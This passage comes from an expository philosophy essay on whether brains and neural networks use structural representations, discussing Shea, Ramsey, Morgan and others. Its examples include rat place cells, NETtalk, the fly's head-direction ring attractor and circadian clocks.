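The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel's account does better here. Gallistel holds that one system represents another if there is a "functioning homomorphism" between them, which Morgan breaks down into three conditions:

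1. The first system is homomorphic with the second.
2. Causal relations establish and sustain the homomorphism, so that changes in the second system affect the first.
3. The first system feeds into the control of movement, and can guide the animal's behaviour towards the second.

Suppose our animal acquired its delays by walking the road, and that they would change if a landslide forced it to take a long detour between the bridge and the inn. The siblings' ages have no such effect on the delays, and the animal doesn't use the delays to deal with the siblings, so only the road qualifies. The causal condition also gives representation a direction, which resemblance lacks, because the layout of the road shapes the brain states and not the other way around. Morgan considers this the most plausible version of the structural account.

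Shea thinks that Gallistel's account of structural representation is too broad. In 1990 Gallistel accepted matches that hold only "by way of an interpretive code", as when written numerals stand for masses although nothing about their shapes puts them in order. Imagine a device with instructions to walk 2 kilometres on symbol K and 5 kilometres on symbol Q. We could order the symbols by the length of the walk each produces, and that order would match the distances to two places. But the device never compares K with Q. Each symbol just triggers its own response, and the supposed relation between them exists only because of those responses. If such a relation were enough for structural representation, we could again invent relations to suit ourselves.

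### Exploited correspondence

On Shea's account, a system can exploit a correspondence between its internal relations and the world when two conditions hold. Its processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the corresponding things in the world and the relation between them must be significant to the system, given its function.

The first condition rules out the "beats" relation, because nothing in the animal's brain responds to it. It also requires sensitivity to be *systematic*, meaning that the system must treat the same relation in the same way wherever it occurs. If a delay of 10 milliseconds makes the animal treat the mill and the bridge as close together, the same delay should have that effect for any other two places. The second condition rules out the siblings and the trains, because they are irrelevant to the animal.

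Shea explains what is significant to a system in terms of *task functions*. These are outcomes the system can bring about in a range of circumstances and is disposed to bring about because of their past effects, through natural selection, learning from feedback or contributing to its survival. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function. A rat that found food in one corner of a room will return there from different starting points and by different routes, so getting to that corner is one of its task functions.

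An exploited correspondence is one that helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. It must do this directly, not because its target happens to match something else that actually explains the performance. Shea holds that an exploited correspondence is sufficient for content, so when V holds between two vehicles, this represents that H holds between the things they correspond to. If the animal goes to the nearer of two feeding places by following the shorter delay, and learned to do so because this gets it fed sooner, then the delays represent how far apart the places are.

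This answers Morgan's complaint about observers, since what the rat achieves and why it keeps doing it are facts about the rat. But it may not always give a single answer. On a flat road, for example, walking times come in the same order as distances, and a hungry animal has reason to care about both. The demand for a direct explanation favours whichever better explains the animal's success, but it isn't obvious which one does.

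The account also rules out some matches that look like representation. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation between the calls that preserves this order. But a vervet that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other calls. The calls are useful because each one correlates with a predator.

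The honeybee's dance is a harder case. A returning bee dances to show others where nectar is, and the differences between dances mirror the differences between directions. This is useful because a bee can follow a dance for a direction that has never come up before, and a slightly wrong dance still sends it roughly the right way. Yet each bee uses only one dance to decide where to fly. Shea therefore denies that the dances are structural representations. On this view, the system must use a relation between parts of a representation during a single task, and systematic differences between its signals aren't enough.

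Sprevak raises a different problem: a model might share structure with its target but represent it for some other reason, such as its causal history. Shea agrees that this can happen. Someone could write a list of names in type of different sizes and stipulate that larger type means a taller person. The sizes would then match the heights, but their content would come from the stipulation. Shea claims only that *some* representations have their content partly because of an exploited match.

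### A car steered by a groove

Ramsey imagines two driverless cars to show that a match can be used without anyone understanding it. Both cars have to get around an S-shaped bend. The first has rods attached to its steering, and pushing a rod inwards turns the wheel the opposite way. The rods respond to whatever touches them, much as a thermostat's strip responds to the cold. The second car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, its drive shaft moves a rudder along the groove, and the rudder turns the front wheels. Ramsey holds that the groove stands in for the road.

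Cummins describes a similar car, in which cogs on the rear axle pull a slotted card past a steering pin. When the slot is to the right of centre, the car steers right. The slot therefore needn't have the same shape as the track. A long right-hand curve, for instance, corresponds to a straight stretch of slot to the right of centre. Craik's point about the tide predictor applies here too, because how the mechanism works is what matters.

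Suppose one centimetre of slot corresponds to one metre of track, and the track bends left after three metres. The car starts with its pin at the beginning of the slot. After three metres, the cogs have pulled three centimetres of card past the pin, the pin meets the part of the slot that veers left, and the wheels turn. The car does this without detecting the bend, so if we had put it down a metre further along the track with its pin still at the beginning of the slot, it would have turned a metre too late.

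Shea adds that if the car is to have the task function of reaching the end of the track, it should be able to get there from various starting points, so it needs a device that sets the pin to match its starting position. From then on, the car keeps the pin matched to its location by combining the distance it has travelled with the spatial relations on the card. Shea points out that if the car instead constantly detected its location and moved the pin accordingly, it would not be exploiting those relations. The card could look the same in both cars, so we couldn't tell by inspecting it whether it was a structural representation.

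The groove satisfies Gallistel's conditions less easily. If someone looked at the road and cut the groove to fit, that would causally link the two. But the groove wouldn't change if the road were re-laid, so it's doubtful that anything sustains the match. One could also say that the groove is just a list of steering instructions, like the roll of a player piano. Shea accepts part of this and treats the pin's sideways position as a steering instruction, but its lengthwise position keeps track of where the car is.

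### Place cells in the rat

The standard biological example is the *hippocampus*, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In the 1970s John O'Keefe and colleagues reported that certain cells in the rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. One of these *place cells* might fire only in the top right corner of a box, and another only halfway along the left-hand side. The activity of a few dozen place cells together indicates very accurately where the rat is.

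So far, the cells could be receptors. If a rat learns to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top right corner fires, it is using a correlation between that cell and that corner, not any relation between cells. The relation that matters to Shea is co-activation, which means that cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. Co-activation develops as the rat explores and the cells fire one after another along its path. The cells aren't physically laid out like a map, since cells for neighbouring places needn't be neighbours in the brain.

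Place cells also fire when the rat isn't at the locations that normally trigger them. While a rat rests or sleeps, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes through its surroundings. Some of these sequences, which neuroscientists call replay, correspond to routes the rat has taken before. Others, which Shea calls preplay, occur before the rat sets off and correspond to the route it is about to take. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported sequences leading to places where the rat had previously found a reward. Two years later, Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reported sequences leading to a place the rat had not yet visited but where it could see food.

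Shea thinks that these sequences allow the rat to plan. Cells for nearby places activate each other, so a shorter sequence means a shorter route. If the rat runs through several routes to the food and takes the one whose sequence finishes soonest, it would be exploiting the match between co-activation and distance, and co-activation would represent that two places are close together. The structure wouldn't have to supply all of the content, because each cell represents its own place by correlating with it when the rat is there. The relations between cells represent how the places are related. But if a new cell were added that had never responded to any place, Shea thinks that its connections to the others would be enough to make it represent one, just as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a location by its position among the other dots.

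Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, use the same cells to illustrate four conditions on structural representation. The vehicle must match something relevant to the task and do the three things Gładziejewski found in maps: guide action, work off-line, and let the system detect errors. Place cells plausibly meet all four, if rats plan with them and correct their maps after mistakes. The groove matches the road and guides action, but the car can't run through it while parked and wouldn't detect that it had left the road. Philosophers disagree about whether off-line use is essential.

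The weak point in the hippocampal case is how the rat chooses a route. The recordings that Shea describes show that the sequences occur, that they correspond to routes, and that many of them lead to rewards, so it is reasonable to think that the rat is planning. But Shea only supposes that the rat compares sequences and picks the shortest. Several computer models choose routes differently, for example by letting a signal spread outwards from the goal through all the cells at once. The rat could also choose by some other means, and the sequence could merely reflect its decision. A good test would be to disturb the relations between the cells while leaving each cell's response to its own place intact. If Shea is right, the rat should still know where it is but choose worse routes.

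Experiments on people give more direct evidence of comparison. Quentin Huys and colleagues had volunteers move among six boxes by pressing a left or right button, with each move winning or losing money. The volunteers never saw the layout and had to learn it by trying the buttons. They then made sequences of three to five moves, and their choices fitted the hypothesis that they were working out the value of whole sequences in advance. They tended to miss the best sequence if it began with a large loss, as though they had stopped considering it at that point. Shea takes this as good evidence that people represent how the boxes are connected, but the volunteers' choices alone don't show which relation between brain states they were using.

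## Ramsey's argument about neural networks and neuroscience

Ramsey thinks that cognitive science has been giving up representations without noticing, because researchers changed their theories but kept the word "representation". *Demands on a representational theory* compares this with an episode in astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the Earth every day, and a solid sphere kept them in place relative to one another. Copernicus explained the same appearance by the Earth's rotation. The stars could then stand still and needed nothing to hold them together, but he and others went on believing in spheres.

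Ramsey's argument about the mind runs roughly as follows:

1. Classical theories explain thinking by positing structural representations and input–output representations, both of which do real representational work.
2. Connectionist and neuroscientific theories posit only receptors and tacit states.
3. Neither receptors nor tacit states do representational work.
4. Connectionist and neuroscientific theories are replacing classical ones.
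5. So cognitive science is moving away from representation and back towards something like behaviourism.

Behaviourists hoped to explain what animals and people do without appealing to inner mental states. But some, such as Clark Hull, posited internal states that mediate between a stimulus and a response. Ramsey sees little functional difference between these and much of what researchers now call representations. When he writes of a return to behaviourism, he means a return to theories like Hull's.

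The argument also bears on beliefs and desires, which we ordinarily use to explain people's actions. They are about things, so they are representations if anything is. If the true theory of the mind contains no representations, nobody has ever believed or wanted anything, a view philosophers call *eliminative materialism*. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, had already argued that one family of connectionist hypotheses would be revolutionary if correct.

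Ramsey's argument is conditional on connectionism being right. Piccinini's post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* lays out the argument in ten steps and includes the truth of connectionism as one of them, but Ramsey replied under the post that he endorses no particular theory of how the mind works, since the evidence isn't in. He also pointed out that someone who finds it crazy to deny that people have beliefs could run the inference backwards and conclude that connectionist models of this sort must be wrong.

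### Input–output and tacit representations

An *input–output representation* is a value that one part of a computing system passes to another. For example, a machine might multiply by repeated addition. Given 3 and 4, it sends two 4s to an adding unit, gets back 8, sends the 8 and another 4, and gets back 12. To explain why the machine reaches the right answer, we have to treat the adding unit's inputs and outputs as standing for numbers. We can also describe the 8 as a pattern of voltages, but that description doesn't explain why the answer is right.

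Sprevak reconstructs how Ramsey applies this to the mind. People turn some representations into others, for example when they hear a question and speak an answer. Classical theories explain this as a computation made up of smaller computations, each of which needs its own representations to work on. Sprevak adds that a single inner state could serve both as an input or output and as part of a model, so an input–output representation could also be a structural one.

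Morgan doubts that explanations by decomposition work like this. Morgan thinks breaking a task into parts gets rid of the inner user because the parts do not handle representations of what the whole task is about. For example, the parts of a system that recognises faces might only compare patches of brightness. Still, Ramsey's case for classical theories rests mostly on structural representations, so he could give up input–output representations without weakening that case much.

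*Tacit* representation is harder to define. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, ties it to the idea that a system can represent information "inexplicitly" through its dispositions, the ways it would behave in various circumstances. For example, a network trained to read text aloud might lengthen the vowel in "cape" but not in "cap", even though no weight in the network stands for the rule about a final "e". The rule is at most implicit in how all the weights together turn letters into sounds.

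Rick Grush's 2008 review of the book describes Ramsey's objection to tacit representations as a mirror image of his objection to receptors. People call a state a receptor representation because certain things reliably cause it, and they call a structure a tacit representation because it reliably causes certain things. But many things have dispositions. Glass is disposed to shatter, and this doesn't mean it represents how to shatter. Ramsey thinks we can describe what the weights dispose a network to do without using the word "representation", and lose nothing.

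If receptors and tacit states count as representations, it is very hard for a theory of the mind to avoid representations. *Demands on a representational theory* describes a hypothetical, purely mechanical account of some mental ability. The account would presumably include inner states that respond to particular inputs, and an architecture that produces the right behaviour. On current usage, the states would represent the inputs and the architecture would represent the know-how, so the account would be representational after all. Ramsey takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

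### Clusters in hidden layers

Most critics have disputed the premise that the newer theories posit only receptors and tacit states. One objection starts from *cluster analysis*, a statistical method for finding which of a network's activation patterns are similar.

A well-known example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. Its input was a window of seven letters from an English text, and its output was the sound of the middle letter. In between was a hidden layer of 80 units, so each letter in its context produced a point in an 80-dimensional activation space. To analyse the trained network, a researcher takes the following steps:

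1. Run the network on many words and record the 80 activations for each letter.
2. Sort the recordings by letter and sound, keeping the "c" in "cat" apart from the "c" in "city", and average the recordings for each pairing.
3. Measure the distance between every two averages.
4. Merge the two closest, and repeat until all the pairings belong to a single branching tree.

The distance between two patterns p and q is the ordinary straight-line distance:

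d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p₈₀ − q₈₀)²]

Suppose there were three units instead of 80, and the "c" in "cat" averaged (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the "k" in "kit" (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and the "a" in "hat" (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The two consonants would be about 0.14 apart, and each would be more than 1 away from the vowel, so the consonants would merge first.

NETtalk's tree had all the vowels on one side and all the consonants on the other, and consonants with similar sounds tended to be close together. Nobody had built the vowel-consonant distinction into the network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks from different random starting weights, which ended up with quite different weights but much the same tree. Paul and Patricia Churchland took findings like these to show that training gives a network something like a map of its domain, in which distances between activation patterns match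 similarities between things.

Morgan endorses Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez's reply to Ramsey, which uses one of Ramsey's own examples against him. Ramsey illustrates structural representation with a family diagram, in which arrows for relations like "married to" connect the names. Someone can use the diagram to work out relationships they never learned. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on the same kind of problem, using two families of twelve people each. Given a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to output the person or people who stood in that relation. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't encode any similarities between people. After training, hidden units responded to features such as a person's generation and branch of the family. Hinton left four of the 104 facts about the families out of the training. The network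 got all four right in one run and three in another.

If the diagram is a structural representation because its structure matches the family's, it seems that Hinton's network should count as one too. Ramsey replies that clustering reveals a scheme of representation only if the hidden units already serve as representations, which is what is in dispute. The distances might be a by-product of how the network sorts its inputs.

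A defender of Ramsey can also object that the clusters are only latent. While NETtalk processes the "c" in "cat", its hidden layer holds a single pattern. The other patterns, and the distances between them, describe only what the layer *would* do if it received other letters. The network can't use the tree that the researcher has drawn from these distances. On this view, the map is just another tacit state, a set of dispositions to respond to inputs.

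Morgan thinks the complaint about tacit states wrongly assumes that explicit information must be like a word printed on a page. A classical computer may scatter the parts of a symbol across its memory, and they make up that symbol only because of how the processor would read them. So the symbol also depends on the system's dispositions. If that doesn't stop the symbol from being a representation, it shouldn't stop the patterns in a network from being representations either.

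Another answer is to choose a different vehicle. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call the weights on all the connections into a single hidden unit a *fan-in*, and propose that a successful network's fan-ins resemble aspects of its task domain. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, so any structure they have is always physically present.

These answers show that something spread out or dispositional can still be a representation, but they leave open whether the network uses the structure. In NETtalk, the nearness of patterns clearly affects the output, because the output layer gives similar sounds to similar patterns. If an unfamiliar word produces a pattern close to those for other hard "c"s, the network will probably pronounce it correctly. But the network never computes anything from the distance between two patterns. Each pattern leads to its own output, much as each vervet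 call leads to its own response, so on Shea's account NETtalk's clusters probably aren't a structural representation. Ramsey's premise holds up fairly well for networks of this kind, in which activity flows once from input to output, but less well for systems in which one inner state helps to determine the next.

### Emulators

Grush accuses Ramsey of leaving out a family of theories that use ideas from control engineering. Their central notion is the *emulator*, or *forward model*, an inner process that uses a copy of a motor command to predict the command's effects.

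Emulators are useful because feedback arrives late. If a hand moves at 40 centimetres a second and signals from the arm take a tenth of a second to reach the brain, the signals put the hand 4 centimetres behind its actual position. An emulator can instead start from its last estimate, calculate where the command should have moved the hand, and correct the result when feedback comes in. In a simple case, the rule is:

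new estimate = prediction + K × (feedback − predicted feedback)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the feedback affects the estimate. If the emulator predicts that the hand has travelled 10 centimetres, the feedback is 2 centimetres more than predicted, and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 10.5 centimetres.

An emulator guides action and corrects itself when its predictions fail. It can also run while the muscles are idle, and Grush has used this to explain mental imagery. These are the features that Gładziejewski found in maps. Grush says that the models are quite unlike classical ones but meet Ramsey's own standard for structural representation, and that Ramsey mentions a few examples only to say that he won't discuss them. (Grush admits that this is his own favourite approach.)

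The example isn't quite decisive, because an emulator needn't be a structural representation. A brain could make the same predictions from a long list that pairs each command with its usual result. An emulator counts as a model in Ramsey's sense only if its parts are related to one another as the arm's positions and movements are, and its predictions depend on this. Grush's point still stands against Ramsey's classification, since theorists who posit emulators that meet these conditions are positing structural representations, even if they are wrong about the brain.

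### How the eyes stay still

In *Structural representations and the brain* (2012), Shagrir argues that structural representations are central to current computational work in neuroscience, using the control of eye movements as the main example.

A brief burst of neural activity can turn the eyes 10 degrees to the right, but they will drift back unless the muscles keep receiving a steady signal. A network in the brainstem and cerebellum, called the neural integrator, supplies this signal. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, describes the network's activity as a memory of eye position.

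Individual neurons lose their activity within a fraction of a second, so the network has to keep itself going. A single equation gives the idea:

τ × dr/dt = −r + w × r + v

Here r is the network's level of activity, v is the burst that commands a movement, and w is the strength of the feedback by which the network excites itself. The term −r makes the activity fade, at a speed that depends on the time τ. If w is exactly 1, the feedback cancels the fading, so r changes only during a burst and then stays at its new level. In effect the network adds up the movements to get a position, which is why people call it an integrator. The feedback has to be very precise. The memory fades over a time of about τ/(1 − w), so if τ is 0.1 seconds, it lasts about 1 second when w is 0.9 and 20 seconds when w is 0.995.

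A *fixed point* of a neural network is a pattern of activity across all its neurons that doesn't change as long as no input arrives. It is an *attractor* if the network returns to it after a small disturbance. Seung reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence that the integrator has a *line attractor*, a continuous line of fixed points, one for each eye position, that the network returns to when something pushes it off the line. If something pushes the network along the line, it stays at the new point.

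Points on the line come in the same order as the eye positions and, more importantly, the network uses this correspondence. A burst for a 10-degree movement shifts the network by the same amount wherever on the line it starts, bringing it to the point for the eye's new position. The relation between two points plays the same role wherever they are on the line. Shea requires this consistency, which NETtalk seems to lack.

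Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, showed that many different networks fit the description of a line attractor. To narrow down the possible networks, they used light to switch integrator neurons on or off in zebrafish. When they briefly silenced some of the neurons, the eyes shifted towards the centre and stayed shifted after the light went off, as one would expect if the neurons' activity stores the eye's position.

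The integrator may not be a model of the eye. Its activity matches the eye's position largely because it holds the eye there, so one could see the activity as a long-lasting motor command and the match as a side effect of its success. Shagrir's example is stronger as a reply to Ramsey's claim about receptors, because the integrator isn't just responding to the eye and passing the effect on.

### The fly's compass

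A fly's sense of direction is a better case, because the fly uses it to decide which way to turn. If a fly keeps turning, it eventually faces the way it began, so a network that keeps track of heading needs a closed loop of fixed points, called a *ring attractor*. Theorists proposed such networks long before anyone observed one. In the usual design, each active neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further round the ring, so only one patch of activity can persist. Signals about turning move this patch, called a bump, one way or the other around the ring.

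In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded brain activity in flies walking on a floating ball. In a doughnut-shaped part of the brain called the ellipsoid body, they found a single bump of activity that moved round as the fly turned. The bump followed landmarks when they were visible. In darkness it still moved with the fly's turns, though errors built up, and it persisted while the fly stood still.

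Recordings alone can't show that the bump is a ring attractor or that the fly uses it. Stimulation gives better evidence. Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues (2017) used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring, and found that a new bump formed there while the old one disappeared, as expected of a ring attractor. Two years later, Jonathan Green and colleagues took flies that were holding a steady course and used a chemical method to move the bump round the ring while the fly's actual heading stayed the same. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position, as though they had been blown off course.

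Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, conclude from work of this kind that the brain definitely builds attractor networks and uses them to compute. Their conclusion is about how the networks behave, so it doesn't by itself establish which of them represent anything. But the fly's compass has much of what Ramsey asks for. Neighbouring places on the ring stand for neighbouring headings, turning signals use that arrangement, and Green and colleagues' flies acted on a wrong heading.

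It would be hard to describe each neuron as a simple receptor for one direction. In the dark, nothing outside the fly indicates which way it is facing, so whether a neuron fires depends on where the bump was a moment ago and how the fly has turned since. We could call the ring a complicated receptor driven by the fly's past movements, but then it becomes unclear how receptors were supposed to differ from structural representations.

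### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Ramsey treats representations as things a theory posits, so we can ask whether the theory needs them. Thomson and Piccinini (2018) reject this framing in *Neural Representations Observed*. They argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, and that these representations are therefore as real as neurons. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini adds that neuroscientists first posited representations in the nineteenth century, when they could not observe them, and have since developed many ways to measure and alter them.

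Drayson, in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that representations still depend on theory, and treats the arguments from observation and from manipulation separately. This is useful in the case of the fly, where Seelig and Jayaraman observed a bump that moves with the fly's heading, and Green and colleagues manipulated it and changed the fly's course. Both results are about as secure as results in neuroscience get, but neither shows that the bump *represents* the heading without an account of what representing involves. Similarly, a mechanic can watch a thermostat's strip bend, and can bend it by hand to turn on the furnace, without settling whether the strip represents the temperature.

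Facchin (2023), in *Neural representations unobserved*, directs a more specific objection at philosophers who think neuroscience is transforming the study of the mind by explaining thought through mechanisms in the brain. Facchin argues that structural representations are the only kind that fits their commitment to mechanisms, and that this commitment also implies such representations should be observable in the activity of neurons. Yet nobody has observed one, at any scale of space or time.

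These claims conflict less than the titles suggest. In the discussion under Piccinini's post, Thomson says that neuroscientists' notion of representation is roughly the receptor notion, and Piccinini thinks that something like Dretske's account is probably the best basis for a theory of representation. If "representation" means that, neuroscientists certainly have observed representations. Facchin's denial concerns structures that resemble what they represent. The fly's compass is an obvious candidate counterexample, since its neurons form a physical ring and experimenters have moved the activity around it. It would count as one only if the relations between places on the ring themselves represent something, as the turning signals suggest they do.

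### What survives

The premise that connectionist and neuroscientific theories posit only receptors and tacit states is false as a generalisation. These theories also posit emulators and ring attractors, and the fly's compass is at least as good a model of its target as the groove in Ramsey's car. Grush argues that Ramsey makes this mistake because he conflates sorting theories by the kind of system they describe with sorting them by the kind of representation they posit. Some classical programs also have tacit states, and some networks have internal models.

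A narrower version of the premise survives. For much of what researchers call representation in brains and networks, they have shown only that it responds reliably to something or disposes the system to behave in a certain way. A unit in a simple network may do nothing more than this. But the premise that such states don't function as representations needs weakening for tacit states, as it did for receptors, because Ramsey has shown only that grounding a disposition isn't *enough* to make something a representation.

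The weaker premises don't support the conclusion that cognitive science is returning to behaviourism. Grush thinks it nearly certain that different kinds of theory will prove best for different mental abilities, so the brain could use representations for some tasks and not for others. This would cast doubt on beliefs and desires only if the tasks done without representations included those we explain by what people believe and want, such as planning a journey. Knowing that a theory is connectionist isn't enough to settle whether they do. *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003), a reply to an earlier paper of Ramsey's, argues that one can always construct a *possible* explanation of a mental ability without using representations, whether the explanation is connectionist or not. The *true* explanation may well need them, but we can't tell whether it does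 from the form of the theory.

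## The argument that the two kinds are one

Ramsey and most of his critics disagree about which theories posit structural representations, but they agree that structural representations differ from receptors. Morgan argues that the two are the same, because once we define both notions properly, anything that satisfies one definition also satisfies the other.

Artiga (2026) explains that opponents of representation typically accuse theories of representation of being too liberal, and that philosophers have turned to structural representations partly to answer this charge. These philosophers hope to keep some of cognitive science's representational explanations without counting every thermostat as a representation. That answer fails if receptors are structural representations, because thermostats would then count too.

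### Covariation and matching structure

The first of the argument's two steps is about measurement. The lower the sun is, the longer a tree's shadow, so the order of the shadow's lengths matches the order of the sun's elevations in reverse. This is why we can use a shadow to measure how high the sun is. On the standard theory of measurement, we can measure a quantity only if there is a homomorphism from the quantity to the states of the instrument. Morgan asks whether someone who measures the sun's elevation with a shadow is using the shadow as a model or as a receptor. Both descriptions seem to fit, since the shadow responds to the sun and its lengths therefore mirror the sun's elevations.

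In many of Ramsey's own examples of receptors, the receptor's state varies in proportion to what it detects. The bend of a thermostat's strip varies this way with temperature, and so does the activity of the fruit fly's heat-sensitive neurons. Morgan calls these analog receptors.

Matching structure is harder to see in what Morgan calls a binary receptor, which has only two states. The oil light on a car's dashboard is an example. Suppose it comes on when the oil pressure is below 1 bar, and consider pressures of 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 4 bar. The light is on for the lower two and off for the higher two. If we count "off" as higher than "on", then for any two pressures p and q:

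if p ≥ q, then light(p) ≥ light(q)

The mapping therefore preserves the order of the pressures. It is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism, because it sends 2 and 4 bar to the same state. A fuel gauge preserves many more differences, but Morgan holds that the oil light is just as much a measuring instrument, though a less discriminating one.

Binary receptors may also be rarer than they seem. Neuroscientists have traditionally thought that an edge cell signals whether an edge is present. Morgan reports an emerging view that such cells signal how far sensory input departs from the brain's prediction, which would make them analog receptors.

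Second, Morgan compares Gallistel's conditions on structural representation with Dretske's on receptors. Gallistel requires that causal relations sustain a homomorphism, and that the homomorphism guide behaviour towards the thing it matches. Dretske requires that a state indicate a condition, and that the system have recruited the state because it does so, to produce movements whose success depends on that condition. The only obvious difference is that Gallistel mentions a homomorphism. But if reliable covariation always involves a homomorphism, Dretske's receptors have one too. Morgan concludes that Gallistel's theory is essentially Dretske's in a different notation. Dretske himself liked to describe representations as maps by which we steer, a phrase he took from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

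The comparison also raises a problem for William Ramsey's example of the shade tree. Someone who plants a tree for its shade is also exploiting a homomorphism that the sun's position sustains, so the example seems to count equally against structural representations. A defender of structural representations could borrow Morgan's reply on Dretske's behalf, that nobody in the shade is using the shadow to deal with the sun, but the same reply would then defend receptors against the example.

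### Circadian clocks

Morgan's main example is the *circadian clock*, a biochemical mechanism found in almost every organism. Its cycle lasts about 24 hours, and daylight *entrains* it, meaning that daylight adjusts it to keep it in step with day and night. The stages of the cycle match the times of day. If one stage comes six hours after another, for example, the corresponding times are also six hours apart.

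The clock meets Gallistel's conditions, because daylight keeps it matched to the time of day and the organism relies on that match to act at the right hour. Gallistel has called it perhaps the simplest well-documented example of a functioning homomorphism in the brain. The clock also meets Dretske's conditions, and he counted it as a representation. Its stage makes one time of day more likely than the others, and natural selection presumably gave the clock its effects for that reason.

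Plants also have these clocks. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves during the night to face the place where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Clocks help *Arabidopsis* plants prepare chemical defences against insects overnight, even without sunlight. These clocks also seem to meet the requirement, set by some philosophers, that a system be able to use a structural representation off-line.

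Morgan concludes that being a structural representation isn't what makes a state mental, not that plants have minds. Ramsey agreed, in correspondence or conversation with Morgan, that plant clocks might count as structural representations. Ramsey cares whether a system uses something as an internal stand-in, and he had already said that a toy car could do this.

Morgan also uses a clock that meets neither Gallistel's nor Dretske's conditions for being a representation. A species of Somalian cavefish has lived in total darkness for over a million years, and its clock takes 47 hours to complete a cycle. According to Morgan, this clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism but doesn't respond to anything outside the fish that it also helps the fish deal with.

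The original experiments are more complicated. Cavallari, Frigato and colleagues (2011), in *A Blind Circadian Clock in Cavefish Reveals that Opsins Mediate Peripheral Clock*, found no daily rhythm in the movements of cavefish kept under 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, whereas zebrafish under the same conditions had a clear one. But the 47-hour figure comes from cavefish fin cells cultured at 22°C. Their cycle took 43 hours at 25°C and 38 hours at 29°C, while that of zebrafish cells stayed close to 24 hours at all three temperatures.

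The researchers also kept live fish in constant darkness for a month and fed them at the same time each day. The cavefish became more active a few hours before each meal. The activity of clock genes in their tissues also followed a daily rhythm, which continued during two days without food. *Life in a dark biosphere*, a later review, likewise reports daily rhythms in regularly fed fish and the longer cycles in cultured cells.

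So mealtimes can set the cavefish's clock, and the clock then prepares the fish for meals. In a fish that eats at the same time every day, this looks like a functioning homomorphism after all. Whether it meets Dretske's conditions depends on the clock's history. Cavallari and colleagues speculate that food may reach the caves at regular intervals. If so, natural selection could have preserved the clock because it keeps track of meals. Otherwise, nothing recruited the clock for this purpose, unless adjusting to a feeding schedule counts as learning.

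If nothing recruited the laboratory fish's clock, it would meet Gallistel's conditions but not Dretske's. The two sets of conditions are therefore not quite equivalent, because only Dretske's require a state to have its present role *because* of what it indicates. This difference concerns the state's history, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to distinguish structural representations by their structure.

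The plants raise a more serious doubt. Ramsey introduced receptors as states that some condition regularly and reliably activates. But when *Lavatera* has been in the dark for three days, the sun isn't activating anything in it, and each stage of its clock follows from the one before through the plant's own chemistry. The stages still indicate the time, so they meet Dretske's conditions, but a self-running clock isn't much like a firing pin. Morgan has shown that a leading definition of receptors also covers things that work rather like models. A defender of the distinction could look for a narrower definition.

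### From a fine scale to a switch

In *Structural and indicator representations*, Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) reach Morgan's conclusion by a different argument. They argue that receptors are a limiting case of structural representations, so the two differ only in degree.

They imagine a scale whose spring stretches in jumps. Spring1 gets 1 centimetre longer at each full gram and doesn't move in between. Spring2 gets 1 centimetre longer at every 2 grams, spring4 at every 4 grams, and so on. This table shows how far four of the springs stretch, in centimetres, under four weights.

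| Weight | Spring1 | Spring2 | Spring4 | Spring8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 g | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.2 g | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 g | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Spring1 distinguishes all four weights, while spring8 distinguishes only the heaviest from the rest. But in every column, a heavier weight never produces a shorter spring, so all the springs preserve the order of the weights. The last spring in the series, springN, stays still until the weight reaches 100 kilograms, so it is in effect a switch that indicates whether something weighs at least that much. Nirshberg and Shapiro see no reason to say that spring1 structurally resembles weight but springN doesn't. If a scale uses springN because of this resemblance, the spring represents weight, though not very precisely.

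They treat the frog's cell the same way. Its firing doesn't vary with how tasty a fly is, but firing and silence still match the presence and absence of flies. They agree with Shea that the vervet monkeys' set of alarm calls isn't a structural representation of how high up the predators are, because the monkeys make no use of that relation. But they think each call *on its own* is a structural representation of its predator.

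Order-preservation is an exact condition and springN satisfies it, so this argument differs from the fallacy that a single grain must be a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. But we can take the series one step further, to a rigid rod that no weight stretches. Every weight then gives the same length, so a heavier weight never gives a shorter one. The rod therefore preserves the order of the weights in this weak sense, although it is useless for weighing.

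SpringN differs from the rod in that its length *depends* on the weight. At the coarse end of the series, then, a spring is useful simply because it indicates something. That its two states also preserve an order doesn't help explain how the scale works. Nirshberg and Shapiro are right that receptors satisfy a loose definition of structural resemblance, but it doesn't follow that receptors are useful because of this resemblance.

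### Whether content causes anything

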